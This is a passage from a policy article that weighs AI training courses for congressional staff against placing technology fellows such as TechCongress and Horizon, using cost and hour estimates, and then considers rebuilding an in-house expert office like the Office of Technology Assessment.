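The cost figures below leave out teaching, recruitment and administration. The Horizon figure includes the extra payments for health care, relocation and professional development listed in Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*.

| | Training existing staff | Placing a fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 15.5 hours of sessions at Stanford, on many subjects | Ten months to two years of work; prior expertise varies |
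| Reach | About 28 staffers per camp | Usually one office per fellow |
| Speed | Days for a briefing, months for a boot camp | Up to a year between application and first day |
| Cost per person | About $1,700 in travel, hotel and food | About $61,000 to $97,000 at TechCongress; up to $134,000 a year for a standard Horizon fellow |
| Authority | Staffers keep the authority they already have | Fellows act through their supervisors |
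| Loyalty | The office employs the staffer | The office directs the fellow, but an outside group pays |
| Turnover | Knowledge leaves when the staffer does | Most fellows leave Congress after their term |
| Outside influence | Organisers choose topics and speakers | Programs choose the fellows |

A briefing is quicker to arrange than a new fellowship placement. Applications for Horizon's 2027 fellowships were due by August 30, 2026, and applicants had to be able to start by August 2027, so a briefing better suits an office that wants help with a bill next month. But a fellow who already works in the office can answer a question the same morning.

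The claim that fellows and ordinary staff differ in loyalty rests mostly on argument. No study seems to have compared the advice the two groups give in similar offices. A fellow has a strong reason to please the office, because it might hire her, but she may also hope for a job at a think tank that depends on the same donors as her fellowship.

Placing people in government doesn't guarantee attention to frontier AI risk either. Nine of the 15 TechCongress fellows in 2026 have AI in their published list of duties, but none of the lists mentions safety testing or loss of control. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft Great American AI Act, has a fellow whose listed work is consumer protection and privacy.

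### 434 hours against 1,800

If 28 staffers attend all 15.5 hours of the boot camp's sessions, they receive 434 person-hours of teaching in total. One full-time fellow works roughly 1,800 hours a year, about four times as many.

The fellow also costs less per hour. Travel, hotel and food at Stanford come to about $110 for each hour a staffer spends in class, while a mid-career TechCongress stipend comes to about $54 for each hour worked. But per person, the fellow costs as much as 57 boot camp places. All these figures would be higher if they included every cost. Horizon received $30.1 million in grants and had placed about 80 fellows before 2026, which averages about $375,000 per fellow, but some of that money paid for other programs and some may be unspent. The number of fellows comes from *Senior Program Associate*, a Horizon Institute for Public Service job advertisement.

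These hours are not equivalent, because staffers spend the 434 hours listening and the fellow spends the 1,800 working. A course pays off only later, when staffers do their own jobs better. One way to compare the two is to estimate how much extra AI policy work each produces:

course: staffers × hours worked per year × share of time on AI × improvement × years it lasts

fellow: hours worked per year × share of time on AI × years served

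Suppose each of the 28 staffers spends 5 percent of a 1,800-hour year on AI, the course makes them 10 percent more effective at it, and the improvement lasts a year. The course then adds the equivalent of 252 hours (28 × 1,800 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 1). A fellow who spends 40 percent of a year on AI adds 720. All these percentages are invented, and fairly small changes to them would reverse the result:

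| What changes | Course | Fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 252 | 720 |
| The improvement lasts three years | 756 | 720 |
| Staffers spend 20 percent of their time on AI | 1,008 | 720 |
| The improvement lasts three years, and the office keeps the fellow for a second year | 756 | 1,440 |

The 10 percent is the most doubtful number, because Stanford doesn't test participants. The formula also assumes that all of the fellow's work is extra. If a colleague would have done most of it equally well, she could be adding very few of the 720 hours. Supervising her takes time too. One of Shorr's interviewees thought he had made more work for the office at first, because colleagues had to fix what he wrote.

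On frontier AI risk alone, the fellow has a clearer advantage in hours. The boot camp probably spends less than two hours on the subject, or at most 56 person-hours for the whole class. A fellow who spent 5 percent of her year on it would spend 90 hours. But the total matters less than whether the hours go to someone who can use them in legislation. If a committee aide drafting a bill learns at Stanford that a safety test with 40 attempts can easily miss a rare failure, and changes the text as a result, that could be worth more than a fellow's year of memos in an office with no part in the bill.

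### Does a trained office make better use of an expert?

Training and placement may work best together. Suppose a fellow warns that a bill would let developers choose their own safety tests. Her chief of staff has to decide whether to use the member's influence to fix it, and he may treat her warning as a technical detail if he has never heard how such tests can mislead. A good course prepares him to ask her which tests she would require and to defend the change to other offices. She can also explain details that a three-day course doesn't have time to cover.

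A trained chief of staff may plausibly get more out of a fellow, but the case for this rests on argument rather than direct evidence. Shorr did conclude that expertise alone isn't enough, because fellows know far more than a congressional office can usefully draw on. But his interviewees mostly solved this problem by having the technologist learn how Congress works, rather than by teaching the office about technology. TechCongress also takes this approach, spending three weeks teaching fellows about memos and committees.

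TechCongress could test whether training supervisors in AI makes their offices more likely to act on a fellow's advice. It would randomly choose half of the offices that agree to host a fellow, and supervisors in those offices would take a short AI course before the fellow arrived. After a year, someone who didn't know which offices had the course would count how often each office had acted on its fellow's advice. With about 15 offices a year, the test would take several years.

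Free help from fellows could discourage offices from hiring their own experts. TechCongress hopes offices will instead value the fellow enough to create a paid job. Thirty-five fellows became staffers, which suggests that this happens fairly often, although some of those offices might have hired a technologist anyway.

### Could Congress hire its own experts?

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks technology fellowships are broadly good, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he also sees them as a sign of weakness. Congress can hire people itself, he told Transformer, so "why are we leaning on the tech private sector to supply brain power"? Zwetsloot and Moore largely agree. Zwetsloot told Politico he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary, and Moore told Roll Call that expertise "needs to live in-house".

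Congress used to have much more technical advice of its own. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise on complex technologies. Over 23 years the office produced about 750 reports at the request of committee heads. Some were quick responses and others were long studies that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve them. The committee that asked for a report got the full text, and every member could read a summary.

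This arrangement solved several problems that courses and fellowships still have. Taxpayers paid for the office, so no company or foundation chose its subjects. One study could serve every member, and the knowledge didn't disappear when a staffer left. But the office closed in the 1990s, despite its balanced board, when Newt Gingrich and his allies pushed for smaller government.

The office's final budget was about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year, or about $187,000 for each of the 535 voting members of Congress. That amount per member is roughly what Horizon pays each of its most senior fellows. Graves also thinks a new office would need a different design, because committees matter less than they did in the 1990s.

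GAO, the audit agency, gave the old office's mission to its science and technology team in 2019. The team has since more than doubled, but it covers far more than AI. Kosar calls it "better than nothing". He argues that Congress could make its support agencies as large as it liked, but that few politicians want to defend the spending because voters assume Congress already has too many staff. Noveck reported in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* that funding for the legislative branch had grown only 8 percent in a decade, and that 27 percent of its budget now goes to the Capitol Police and building renovation.

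Pay is another obstacle, since AI companies offer salaries and shares that Congress can't match. Kosar accepts that a congressional agency wouldn't attract the leading experts, but thinks it could hire people who know far more than the average legislator. Such hires could probably explain a safety report, but finding out whether a frontier model can help build a weapon takes rarer skills.

Britain has tried to attract people with those skills by exempting its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits, which makes it easier to compete with AI companies for staff. But the institute is part of the government, and Parliament has no comparable team. The institute's parent department also brings people in from industry for a year at a time, which raises the same questions about loyalty as the American fellowships. Germany never closed its parliamentary technology office, and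 that office published a study of generative AI for legislators about six months after ChatGPT appeared. This shows that a permanent office can work quickly, at least on a broad overview.

Permanent experts are more likely than fellows to have outdated experience of AI. Someone who left an AI company five years ago has never worked on today's frontier models, while a fellow may have been testing them last month. Congress could reduce this problem by regularly sending its experts to visit AI laboratories and by continuing to host fellows.

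A smaller step would be for Congress to hire more of the fellows it already has. Moore estimated in 2023 that about 60 technologists on staff would be enough to have one in the room whenever Congress discussed any policy, and he hoped to reach that number by 2026. A standard Horizon fellow costs $134,000. At that rate, 60 technologists would cost about $8 million a year, less than a fifth of the old office's budget in today's money. At the end of 2025, TechCongress counted 35 of its alumni on congressional staff.
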